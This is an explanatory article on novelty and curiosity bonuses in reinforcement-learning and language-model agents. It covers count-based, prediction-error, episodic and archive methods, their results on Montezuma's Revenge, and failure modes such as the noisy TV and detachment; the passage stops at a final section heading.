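# Novelty-seeking in language-model agents: how it is built, tested and goes wrong

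## What is novelty-seeking, and how is it built into a learning agent?

Novelty-seeking means choosing actions by how new their results would be, either in addition to how well they serve a task or instead of it. For example, a novelty-seeking program might open a door because it has not opened that door before. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and researchers there have worked on it since about 1990. More recently, they have applied it to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. These models can also play games or test software when other programs carry out the actions they write. Most of the vocabulary and nearly all of the mathematics come from the earlier work.

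### The agent loop and the trouble with rare rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts upon. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the loop that joins them. The agent starts in some state, such as a position in a maze. It performs an action, such as a step to the left. The environment returns a new state and a reward, which is just a number, and the loop repeats until the episode (one game, one attempt) ends. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the total reward over the long run:

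r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as the next one.

Extrinsic reward is what the environment gives the agent for doing the task, such as points or a finished level. Researchers call it dense if it arrives after almost every action. Crude exploration is then enough, because an agent that takes an occasional random action will stumble on improvements. Sparse reward arrives only after a long and specific sequence of actions. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game whose first level has 24 rooms with traps, keys and locked doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once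 every few million. Until the agent finds that key, every policy scores zero, so the learning algorithm can't tell which policies are better.

Even an agent that has found some reward faces a choice between exploration and exploitation. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Trying them all equally wastes most of the coins on bad machines, but settling early on the one that has paid best so far may mean missing a better one.

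Novelty enters as a second source of reward. The software around the policy computes a number of its own at every step and adds it to whatever the environment pays:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, which is often zero for hundreds of steps at a time, and r_int is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. The intrinsic reward might, for example, be large in unfamiliar states and small in familiar ones. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two students who have the same mathematics homework, one doing it because it is interesting and the other for the grade. The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one. At β = 0 the agent is an ordinary reward-maximiser, and at a very large β the task hardly affects what it does.

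Training uses the sum, but researchers usually judge the finished agent on r_ext alone, as Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up*. The intrinsic reward for a state also shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with it, so the agent's own visits reduce the reward it is trained to seek. No value of β suits every task, because the right one depends on the scale of the environment's rewards. Badia and colleagues tried maximum values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on hard-exploration Atari games and got the best average at 0.3.

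Some theorists treat intrinsic reward as the whole objective rather than an add-on. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) reviews theories of animal behaviour that take this view. In these theories, food and water matter because they keep the animal able to pursue intrinsic reward. Engineers have mostly kept intrinsic reward as an add-on, weighted by β.

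### Novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress

The formula does not specify what r_int should measure. "New", "surprising" and "informative" refer to different quantities, though people use the words interchangeably in ordinary speech. Agents built on these quantities behave differently.

Novelty is how unfamiliar a state or outcome is, given what the agent has encountered before. If someone has never walked down a particular street in their town, that street is novel to them, even if it looks exactly like the streets on either side.

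Surprise is how far an outcome departs from the agent's prediction, and engineers usually measure it as prediction error. An event can be surprising without involving anything new, as when a front-door key fails to turn one morning. Psychologists distinguish the two. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, detecting novelty requires checking memory, while surprise requires an expectation that the event contradicts. *Novelty is not surprise* studied people working through a long sequential task. It defined the novelty of a state by how rarely that state had come up, and the surprise of a transition by how unlikely the next state was, given the previous state and the action. In its model of the participants' behaviour, people used novelty to guide exploration and surprise to set how fast they revised what they had learned.

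Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Someone who thinks her lost keys are equally likely to be in her coat or her car, and then finds them in the coat, has gained exactly one bit. Formally,

IG = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, use television static to separate it from surprise. Each frame of static defeats prediction, so surprise stays high for as long as the agent watches (researchers call this trap the noisy TV), but no frame helps to predict a later one, so the information gain is close to nothing.

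Learning progress is how fast the agent's predictions are improving, not how wrong they are. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recalls learning to juggle three balls. He kept them up for one second, then two, then four, and grinned in the mirror at each advance. If e is the prediction error on some event before a piece of learning and e′ is the error afterwards, progress is e − e′. It is zero both for a skill the agent has already mastered and for one that is too hard for it to learn.

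Information gain and learning progress are closely related. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues treat information gain as one way of measuring learning progress. In practice, calculating information gain requires explicit probabilities, while the simplest form of learning progress requires only two measurements of an error.

### Counting visits

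The simplest novelty reward keeps a tally. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus is

β/√N(s).

The bonus is divided by the square root of N because an agent's uncertainty about what a state leads to shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, much as a poll's margin of error shrinks with the number of people asked. A bonus of β/N shrinks too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

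Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. It has opened the left door 100 times and received a reward of 0.3 each time. It has opened the right door 4 times and received no reward. The left door's bonus is β/√100 = 0.1β, and the right door's is β/√4 = 0.5β.

| β | Left door: 0.3 + 0.1β | Right door: 0 + 0.5β | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | left |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.15 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | tie |
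| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | right |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | right |

The agent's choice switches from the left door to the right at β = 0.75, but the switch is temporary. At β = 1, three more unrewarded openings bring the right door's count to 7 and lower its bonus to 0.38. The left door's total is 0.40, so the agent returns to it. After 65 more openings of the left door, its bonus has fallen enough for the agent to try the right door once more. These visits become rarer and stop after the right door's twelfth opening, because 1/√12 is about 0.29 and the left door gives a reward of 0.3 even without a bonus. With a larger β, the agent explores longer. At β = 2, it opens the right door about a dozen times before it first returns to the left.

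This arithmetic covers a single step. An agent that maximises long-run reward also counts the discounted bonuses for what lies beyond a door, so a door leading to ten unseen rooms is worth much more than its own bonus of β/√N.

Tallies break down on images. Almost every frame of a video game differs from every earlier frame by a few pixels, so almost every count is zero and everything looks new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a pseudo-count, which they extract from a density model, a program that assigns each frame a probability on the basis of the frames so far. Let ρ be the probability the model assigns to a frame, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to the same frame after training on it once more. If the model were an honest tally with N̂ visits out of n̂, then

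ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1),

and solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For a state that made up 2 of 100 frames, ρ is 2/100 and ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula returns exactly 2. The formula improves on plain counting when a frame has never appeared but resembles others. If training on such a frame raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is about 5, and the agent treats the frame as if it had already seen it about five times.

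They tested the idea on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. By the end of the trial, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these figures but in the right order, and the one for the far side was near zero when the chicken first crossed. To train agents, they used the bonus β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count and β = 0.05, so an entirely new frame earns 0.5. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents scored close to zero, their agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600 points. They also added the bonus to A3C, a common learning algorithm, and trained it on 60 Atari games. The number of games on which it failed to do much better than random play fell from 15 to 10.

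The same work proves that, for a broad class of density models, information gain never exceeds 1/√N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. An agent rewarded according to pseudo-count therefore explores at least as much as one rewarded according to information gain.

### Paying for prediction errors

Another family of methods trains a network to predict something and rewards the agent for the network's errors, because predictions are poor where the agent has little experience.

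The obvious thing to predict is the next screen. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain what goes wrong with an agent that looks at a tree in a breeze. No network will predict where each leaf goes, so the error stays high and the reward keeps coming, although the leaves have no bearing on anything the agent does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) therefore makes its predictions in a space that leaves out such things:

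1. An encoder network φ turns the screens before and after an action, s and s′, into lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model takes φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses the action a that led from one to the other. The encoder learns from these guesses. Leaf positions do not help to identify the action, so nothing in the training preserves them.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and a and predicts φ(s′).
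4. The forward model's error becomes the intrinsic reward: r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η a scaling factor.

The main test was a maze in the game *Doom* with a single reward, for finding a vest. In the hardest version, reaching the vest took about 350 steps under perfect play. The agent without a bonus never found it, and neither did an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels. With ICM, 66% of runs reached a perfect score, which presumably means two out of three, since the protocol was three runs per method. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with the game's own rewards switched off, the ICM agent still got through more than 30% of the first level, dodging and killing enemies along the way. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying early cuts off the supply of new screens, so curiosity alone would give the agent a reason to learn to survive. The agent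 got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear.

Random Network Distillation (RND) gives up on predicting what happens next. Burda and colleagues take a neural network with random weights, freeze it, and train a second network to imitate its output on the screens the agent sees:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where x is the current screen, f the frozen target and f̂ the imitator. The target's output means nothing in itself. The imitator has simply had practice on familiar screens and none on new ones, so its error picks out the new ones. As a check they trained an imitator on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on fresh images of that digit.

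A meaningless target is useful because it can remove two causes of prediction error that are unrelated to novelty. A predictor may be wrong because it has seen too few similar examples, because the outcome is random, because it lacks the information or capacity to get it right, or because training failed to find a good solution that exists. Only the shortage of examples amounts to novelty. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same screen, which removes randomness, and a predictor with enough capacity to match that network removes errors caused by missing information or capacity. Poor training can still cause errors.

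Two further choices helped RND work at scale. The researchers divided the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, because raw errors vary enormously between games and during training. They also estimated the future value of the two rewards separately, and included intrinsic rewards from after "game over" in the intrinsic estimate. If those rewards stopped counting when the agent died, it would become too cautious to try a risky jump toward a hidden room.

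RND agents trained without any extrinsic reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. When agents received the extrinsic reward as well as the bonus, the best one often found 22. Their mean score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a bonus. When Burda and colleagues replaced only the bonus with one based on errors in predicting the next state, as in ICM, the mean score fell to 400.

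They also report a task that RND rarely solves. The last room of the level is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, each usable once. To finish, the agent must pass up easier doors that would give an immediate reward and save the keys for later. RND's novelty bonus is too small to make up for the lost reward, so the agent rarely found this strategy. Despite this limit, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still pairs PPO with RND for experiments on this game.

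### Memory within an episode, and an archive of places to return to

Count bonuses and RND both wear out. In the limit they amount to persistent novelty, a measure under which anything once visited never counts as new again, and the agent then earns nothing for walking back through a familiar corridor to reach what lies beyond it. Badia and colleagues designed the Never Give Up agent around this problem. Its main bonus depends on a memory that starts empty in every episode:

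r_episodic = 1/(√ΣK + c).

The agent encodes each screen with a network that learns by guessing actions, as ICM's encoder does. It then finds the nearest neighbours of the current encoding among those stored earlier in the episode. The similarity K is 1 for an identical encoding and falls toward 0 with distance, so the sum ΣK acts as an approximate visit count and the whole expression approximates 1/√N. The constant c keeps the bonus finite when nothing similar is in memory. To account for novelty over the whole of training, the agent multiplies this episodic bonus by a number between 1 and 5 that depends on the RND error. The bonus is therefore small when the agent doubles back within an episode, but every room yields it again in the next episode, and it can be up to five times as large for rooms that have stayed rare throughout training.

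A novelty bonus that never fades would keep distorting the agent's play. To avoid this, the researchers train one network to learn 32 policies at once, with the weight on the bonus, β, ranging from 0 to 0.3. They then score the policy with β = 0, which ignores the bonus.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Never Give Up averaged 10,400 points, the same as its base agent with a plain RND bonus. It did better than that simpler agent on *Pitfall!*, a game on which earlier methods of this kind had never scored above zero. There it averaged 8,400 points and visited 46 rooms per episode, crossing 14 of them before the first reward. In a one-policy version, removing the long-term factor cut the *Montezuma's Revenge* score from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised the *Pitfall!* score from 9,400 to 15,200. The same episodic formula appears in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which describes a later agent.

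Go-Explore dispenses with the bonus. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, trace the failures of earlier agents to detachment and derailment. Detachment means that the agent loses track of interesting places it had only begun to explore. Derailment means that it sets out for a promising place, and its own exploratory moves knock it off the path before it gets there. Their remedy is an archive, which grows by repeating four steps:

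1. Pick a state from the archive, at random but with a preference for promising ones.
2. Go back to it without exploring on the way. The simplest method is to reload a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
4. Assign every state met along the way to a cell, a coarse and shrunken version of the screen that lumps near-identical frames together. Add any new cell to the archive, and for a known cell keep whichever route is shorter or scores higher.

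A cell counts as novel here if the archive does not already hold it. *Go-Explore* (2019), the group's first paper on the method, compares exploration to switching on the lights in one room of a house, then in the adjacent rooms, until the whole house is lit. The exploration phase yields fixed sequences of actions that would fail if the timing changed even slightly, so a further phase trains a policy to reproduce the best of them with randomness added to the game.

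That policy averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the researchers defined cells by room, position, level and keys held instead of by shrunken screens, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Reloading saved states is a large advantage that no human player has, and the archive may matter less than the reloading. A robotics experiment partly addresses this question. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. Go-Explore solved the task, but a count-based bonus over the same cells found no reward, even with 50 times as many frames. A good definition of "new" was therefore not enough without a reliable way to return to the frontier, though the experiment does not show how much of the benefit would remain if the agent had to return without reloading.

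### Learning progress as a reward

Learning progress is the oldest answer to the leaves and the static, and on paper the cleanest. Schmidhuber recounts the steps. In 1990 he paid an agent in proportion to its predictor's errors, which assumes that a large error is about to shrink. In 1991 he gave up that assumption, because in a random environment such an agent heads for the noise, and paid for improvement instead:

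r_int = error before learning − error after learning.

The 1991 system estimated this difference indirectly, using a second network that learned to predict how much the first would change. Noise eventually brought little reward because it changed the first network little in the long run. By 1995 the reward was information gain, the divergence between beliefs before and after an observation. The general version from 2008 rewards the agent for every bit it saves when it finds a shorter description of its whole history. A dark room brings no reward because the agent has already compressed it, and static brings none because it can't be compressed. Reward comes from observations between these extremes, such as a song that is new enough to teach the listener something but familiar enough to learn.

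Measuring progress properly takes a lot of computation because the predictor must be tested repeatedly on old data. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way of doing this was known, Burda and colleagues called such methods hard to scale, and Schmidhuber himself listed efficient measurement as an open problem. Azar and colleagues found a substitute that needs less computation. Their method makes two predictions of a future observation, one of which ignores the latest input, and rewards the agent with the difference between their errors. Static affects both predictions equally, so it cancels out. They tested the method on small two-dimensional navigation tasks, which are much simpler than a full video game.

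### The scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*

Researchers used the game as a benchmark, and the scores from 2016 to 2020 show how well these ideas worked. ICM has no score because its inventors did not test it on the game.

| Agent | Source of the score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Burda and colleagues | 4,753 |
| PPO with no bonus | Burda and colleagues | 2,497 |
| Next-state prediction error | Burda and colleagues | 400 |
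| Pseudo-counts (2016) | Burda and colleagues | 3,700 |
| RND (2018) | Burda and colleagues | 8,152 |
| Never Give Up (2020) | Badia and colleagues | 10,400 |
| Go-Explore, cells from screens (2020) | Ecoffet and colleagues | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge (2020) | Ecoffet and colleagues | 1,731,645 |

The scores in the column can't be used to rank novelty measures, because the runs differed in scale. Most RND runs used about 2 billion frames, while Never Give Up used 35 billion, and a larger RND run scored 10,070. The informative comparisons are within a single study, especially the one where changing the prediction problem made the difference between scores of 8,152 and 400.

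### Where a language model comes in

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading an observation, writing an action and receiving the result. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory and tools and carries out the actions. Novelty-seeking can be built into such a system in three places.

The model may choose actions by novelty. The scaffold prompts it to prefer what it has not tried, or shows it a record of visited places or a computed score, and the model writes the next move. No weights change. Unless the scaffold computes a combined score, there is no β to set the balance between novelty and task, so the balance depends on how the model responds to a few sentences of instruction. Intelligent Go-Explore takes this approach, giving a language model the choices that Go-Explore leaves to heuristics and chance.

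Developers may instead train the model on a novelty reward. The language model is then the policy in the full sense, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise the total reward. Here r_int measures how new the model's text is, or how new the states it reaches are. The points above about choosing β and the shrinking bonus still apply.

The model may instead judge novelty for another learner, which does the acting. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) built a forerunner of this arrangement in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*. Their opening example is an agent that has to make an omelette in a large house. A bonus for new states sends it through every room when it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove, and a kitchen with appliances of another colour counts as a new place. Descriptions in words leave out such differences. One of their agents therefore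 received its usual bonus for new states plus another for new descriptions, such as a message that it had opened a door. The second bonus was given only the first time a description appeared in an episode. Across 13 sparse-reward tasks in two families of grid-based games, the versions with language did 47–85% better than the same methods without it. The description bonus did worse when it replaced the state bonus, because messages can be rare and the agent still has to reach the places that trigger them. The games supplied the descriptions. A large language model could write them for environments that have none, and Mu and colleagues mention concurrent work by Tam and colleagues that used pretrained models to do this in 3D worlds.

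## How does a reward for novelty lead trained agents astray?

Every bonus in the last section is a substitute for how much a step will help the agent find reward later, which the agent can't measure directly. Often the substitute works well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. An agent with ICM's encoder collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, although points played no part in its training. The researchers suggest this is because game designers lay out levels so that seeking new things tends to advance the player. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random play. Agents fail in several distinct ways when pursuing the bonus doesn't help with the task.

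### The noisy TV

The best-known failure is the noisy TV, which traps agents rewarded for surprise. Suppose a screen in a maze shows 0 or 1 with equal probability each time the agent looks. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 forever. Suppose also that the agent can learn to predict a nearby room, where the error on the nth visit is 1/n. From the fifth visit on, the room's error is below 0.25, so an agent rewarded for prediction error earns more reward by watching the screen.

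| Visit n | Room: error | Screen: error | Room: learning progress | Screen: learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the bonus is the prediction error, the room's bonus is larger than the screen's for the first three visits, equal on the fourth, and smaller after that. A room the agent has never entered would give a bonus of 1, but the agent has to leave the screen to find one. If the bonus is learning progress, which for the room is 1/n − 1/(n + 1), the screen gives no bonus once the predictor has settled on 0.5. Some theoretical "knowledge-seeking" agents, which value only information, ignore the coin for the same reason.

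A count-based bonus, by contrast, soon shrinks on the coin screen, because the agent keeps seeing the same two pictures and their counts grow. The same happens with a TV that has only a few channels. Static never shows the same picture twice, so a plain count treats every frame as new, and the bonus can keep the agent watching.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they built a maze to demonstrate it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal and received a reward only on arrival. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a TV and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

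One of the agents in that maze used ICM's encoder, which should discard whatever the agent does not control. But the agent controls the TV, and a new picture is good evidence that it pressed the button, so the encoder does not discard the pictures. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness as giving the agent a remote control.

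The random element can be much less conspicuous than a TV. In their work on RND, Burda and colleagues investigated why an agent rewarded for next-state prediction error scored only 400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous move at random ("sticky actions"). By the end of training, the agent was going back and forth between two rooms. No predictor can tell whether one more step at the boundary will carry the agent across, so the error there never disappears. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. Animated scenery later distracted an agent trained to play *Pokémon*.

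An agent can also produce unpredictable images through its own actions. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained ICM agents in randomly generated 3D mazes where the standard actions include firing a weapon. The agents learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition, which the researchers call "couch-potato" behaviour. With the task reward switched off, ICM scored 72 on a measure of maze coverage, while an agent with no reward scored 191. Removing the weapon hardly helped, as ICM scored 87 and the agent with no reward scored 217. Based on videos, the researchers suspect that the ICM agent then stayed close to richly textured walls, where a small turn changes the view most.

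### Repairs for the noisy TV

Savinov and colleagues proposed paying for distance instead of error. However strange the next channel looks, it is only one step away from the last one. They trained a network to judge whether two views lie within a few steps of each other, using pairs of views from the agent's own wanderings. The agent starts each episode with an empty memory and compares every new view with the stored ones. Its bonus is

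b = α(β − C),

where C is near 1 if more than about a tenth of the stored views are within easy reach and near 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the size of the bonus, and β, usually 0.5 here, sets the point at which it turns negative. Only views that earn a large enough bonus enter the memory. Otherwise the view from one step ago would always be there, and nothing would ever count as far away.

In mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal, each arrival at the goal earned 10 points. This agent averaged 24.7 points, compared with 11.2 with ICM and 8.6 with no bonus. Training the distance network alongside the policy raised the average to 40.5.

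The researchers also tested it with a TV. They filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a picture and added an action that swapped the picture for a random one from a set of 30. The table gives average scores in the easier version of the maze. The last row shows a reference agent that receives a bonus for each new patch of floor, using map coordinates the other agents do not have.

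| Agent | No TV | TV with 30 pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.0 | 8.5 | −69% |
| ICM | 23.8 | 6.9 | −71% |
| Reachability, network trained first | 26.2 | 13.1 | −50% |
| Reachability, network trained alongside | 41.6 | 18.5 | −56% |
| True map coordinates | 56.7 | 37.4 | −34% |

The repair helps, but the reachability agents still lost half their score or more. The comparison is also weaker evidence about curiosity than it first appears, because an agent with no curiosity bonus lost 69%. Covering a quarter of the view and adding a useless action seems to make the maze harder for every agent.

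*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) rewards an agent for prediction errors that are new. ICM and RND use only the overall size of the error, but this method uses the full list of differences between prediction and observation. A memory stores the errors from the current episode. A second network, trained across episodes, uses that memory to try to reconstruct the current error, and the agent's reward is the difference between the reconstruction and the actual error. If the agent keeps failing to predict something in the same way, the network learns to reconstruct the failure and the reward falls. The researchers expected the network to handle static too, by learning to copy its input to its output.

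They tested this in a 3D maze where the agent carried the TV with it and could watch fresh static at any time. Adding the memory to RND improved its results by about 25%. The combination scored about 0.9, against 0.85 for an agent with no bonus, and was the only curious agent in the test to beat that baseline. RND struggled even though its target was frozen, because the static kept producing images that the imitator had not been trained on. The memory reduced the TV's attraction but didn't remove it. When the researchers measured the bonus at selected moments, the TV still earned more than anything else in the maze, including the goal.

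Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress, which earlier researchers had found too expensive to measure. Their method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), trains two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

r_int = expected error before the update − actual error now,

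with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Static produces the same error before and after, so it earns roughly nothing from early in training. Keeping a copy of the old predictor and subtracting the two raw errors would be simpler, but the result can be negative even when the model has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that using the expected error avoids this. Under their assumptions, which include well-behaved Gaussian noise, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise it is at least a fixed multiple of that gain.

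In a first test on images of handwritten digits, one kind of transition was predictable and the other random. LPM's reward fell to zero for both within about 150 steps. AMA, the method from *How to Stay Curious*, subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise from the prediction error. Its reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it rewarded the two kinds differently enough to draw an agent toward the random one.

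A second test used Mountain Car, a standard control problem, and measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Agent | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with ICM-style features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
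| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but without noise LPM covered clearly less than two of its rivals. Its lead under noise is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 points. The pattern was similar in a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. Hou and colleagues report that LPM visited the most states with a wall of static (1,434) and with an action that triggered random pictures (1,340), but a rival that rewards distance from past states visited slightly more when there was no noise. LPM looks like a good choice for an environment known to be noisy, but the case for using it everywhere is weaker.

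### People in a partly random environment

Hou and colleagues took inspiration from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. If people explore that way, they should soon lose interest in a noisy TV. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*.

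Participants moved between images on a computer by choosing one of three disks under each image. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent participants back toward the start. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a random image from a set of 50 that contained no reward. Under each of those images, two disks led to another random image from the set and the third led back to the path.

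Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each person's path almost always led to the same one. Its value differed from person to person, so people who kept reaching the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for something better, while those already getting 4 francs had none.

The analysis covered 57 people. The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region, and their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept returning to the region, although they had already found the best prize. The participants were not simply lost, since 30 of the 57 later drew a map that showed the whole path from the traps to the last step before the goal.

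The researchers then fitted four learning algorithms to people's choices. One rewarded novelty, one surprise and one information gain, while the fourth had no intrinsic reward. Novelty fitted best by a wide margin, with information gain second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. An agent seeking information gain would have learned that the region was random and stopped going there. But the region had 50 images, so each one stayed fairly rare and a novelty-seeking agent would still be rewarded for returning.

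This is good evidence that people can be distracted by something like a noisy TV, with some qualifications. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their participants were in effect changing channels rather than watching static, and compare the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media. Participants were not penalised for the time or effort they spent exploring. The researchers' models have about 30 parameters, and they present the winning one as a summary of what people did, without claiming that it describes the underlying thought process. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that inspired LPM, though perhaps people track learning progress in some tasks and novelty in others.

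### Lingering near danger

RND agents developed a habit that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* that it could get reliably, it often started playing with hazards, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull, standing between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the rarity of dangerous positions, though unpredictability is the more obvious explanation. These positions are hard to reach, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones and they continue to look new.

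That habit may have done the agent little harm, since it had already taken the rewards it knew about. Le and colleagues measured a case where the harm was large. In Lava-Crossing, a small grid game, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. An agent with no bonus scored 78 out of a possible 100 or so. Adding RND cut the average to 25, though scores varied enormously between runs, and ICM cut it to 56. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to states near the lava, which are hard to predict and often fatal. Adding their surprise memory raised the scores to 71 for RND and 85 for ICM, so only the ICM version beat the agent with no bonus.

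One problem is that dying carries little penalty for a curious agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues hid "game over" from their agents, so dying was just another event. The agents still tended to avoid it, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. That deterrent works only as long as the start is more predictable than the hazard. Ecoffet and colleagues saw a related problem in a version of Go-Explore that used a trained policy during exploration. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It then often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives left, and a bug stopped it from going further. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed this by ending the episode at the first death.

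A penalty for damage is the more general remedy, but it can also discourage exploration. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a robot searching a disaster area for survivors. Early on, exploring is much more likely to damage the robot than to find anyone, so the penalty may teach it not to explore at all. Similarly, many actions in *Pitfall!* lose a few points, and agents trained on the score alone learn to stand still or move around only near the start.

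### Detachment and derailment

An agent can also fail without noise or danger, because a novelty bonus is used up as the agent collects it. *Go-Explore* illustrates this failure, called detachment, with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent happens to enter the west maze and explores half of it. Then a few random moves take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze completely. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the way there no longer earns a bonus. The network has probably also forgotten the route, since training on new experience tends to overwrite earlier learning.

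Two simple remedies have drawbacks. Letting the bonus slowly grow back might only restart the same cycle. Storing past experience and training on it again would work in principle, but the store would have to be very large to keep the abandoned route until the agent needed it.

Derailment affects agents that do remember the route back to a promising place. Most agents rely on occasional random moves to reach new states, because a bonus rewards a state only after the agent has reached it. They keep making random moves on the way back, which can throw them off the route. Suppose the route takes 100 exact moves and the agent replaces 5% of its moves with random ones. It will complete the route without a random move only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). The problem gets worse as routes become longer and more precise, and hard games require long, precise routes.

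*Go-Explore* offers both ideas as hypotheses about why earlier agents did badly, and its archive, described in the last section, is meant to address both. With cells defined by room and position, the 2019 version averaged 59,494 points on *Pitfall!*, where bonus-driven agents had so far failed. That result fits the hypotheses, but the agent also trained in a game without randomness that it could reload at will, which may explain part of the score. Never Give Up, which renews the bonus, later did well on the same game without an archive. Renewing the bonus evidently works better than *Go-Explore* suggested, though the agent with the archive scored far more.

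### Bonuses that fade before the goal

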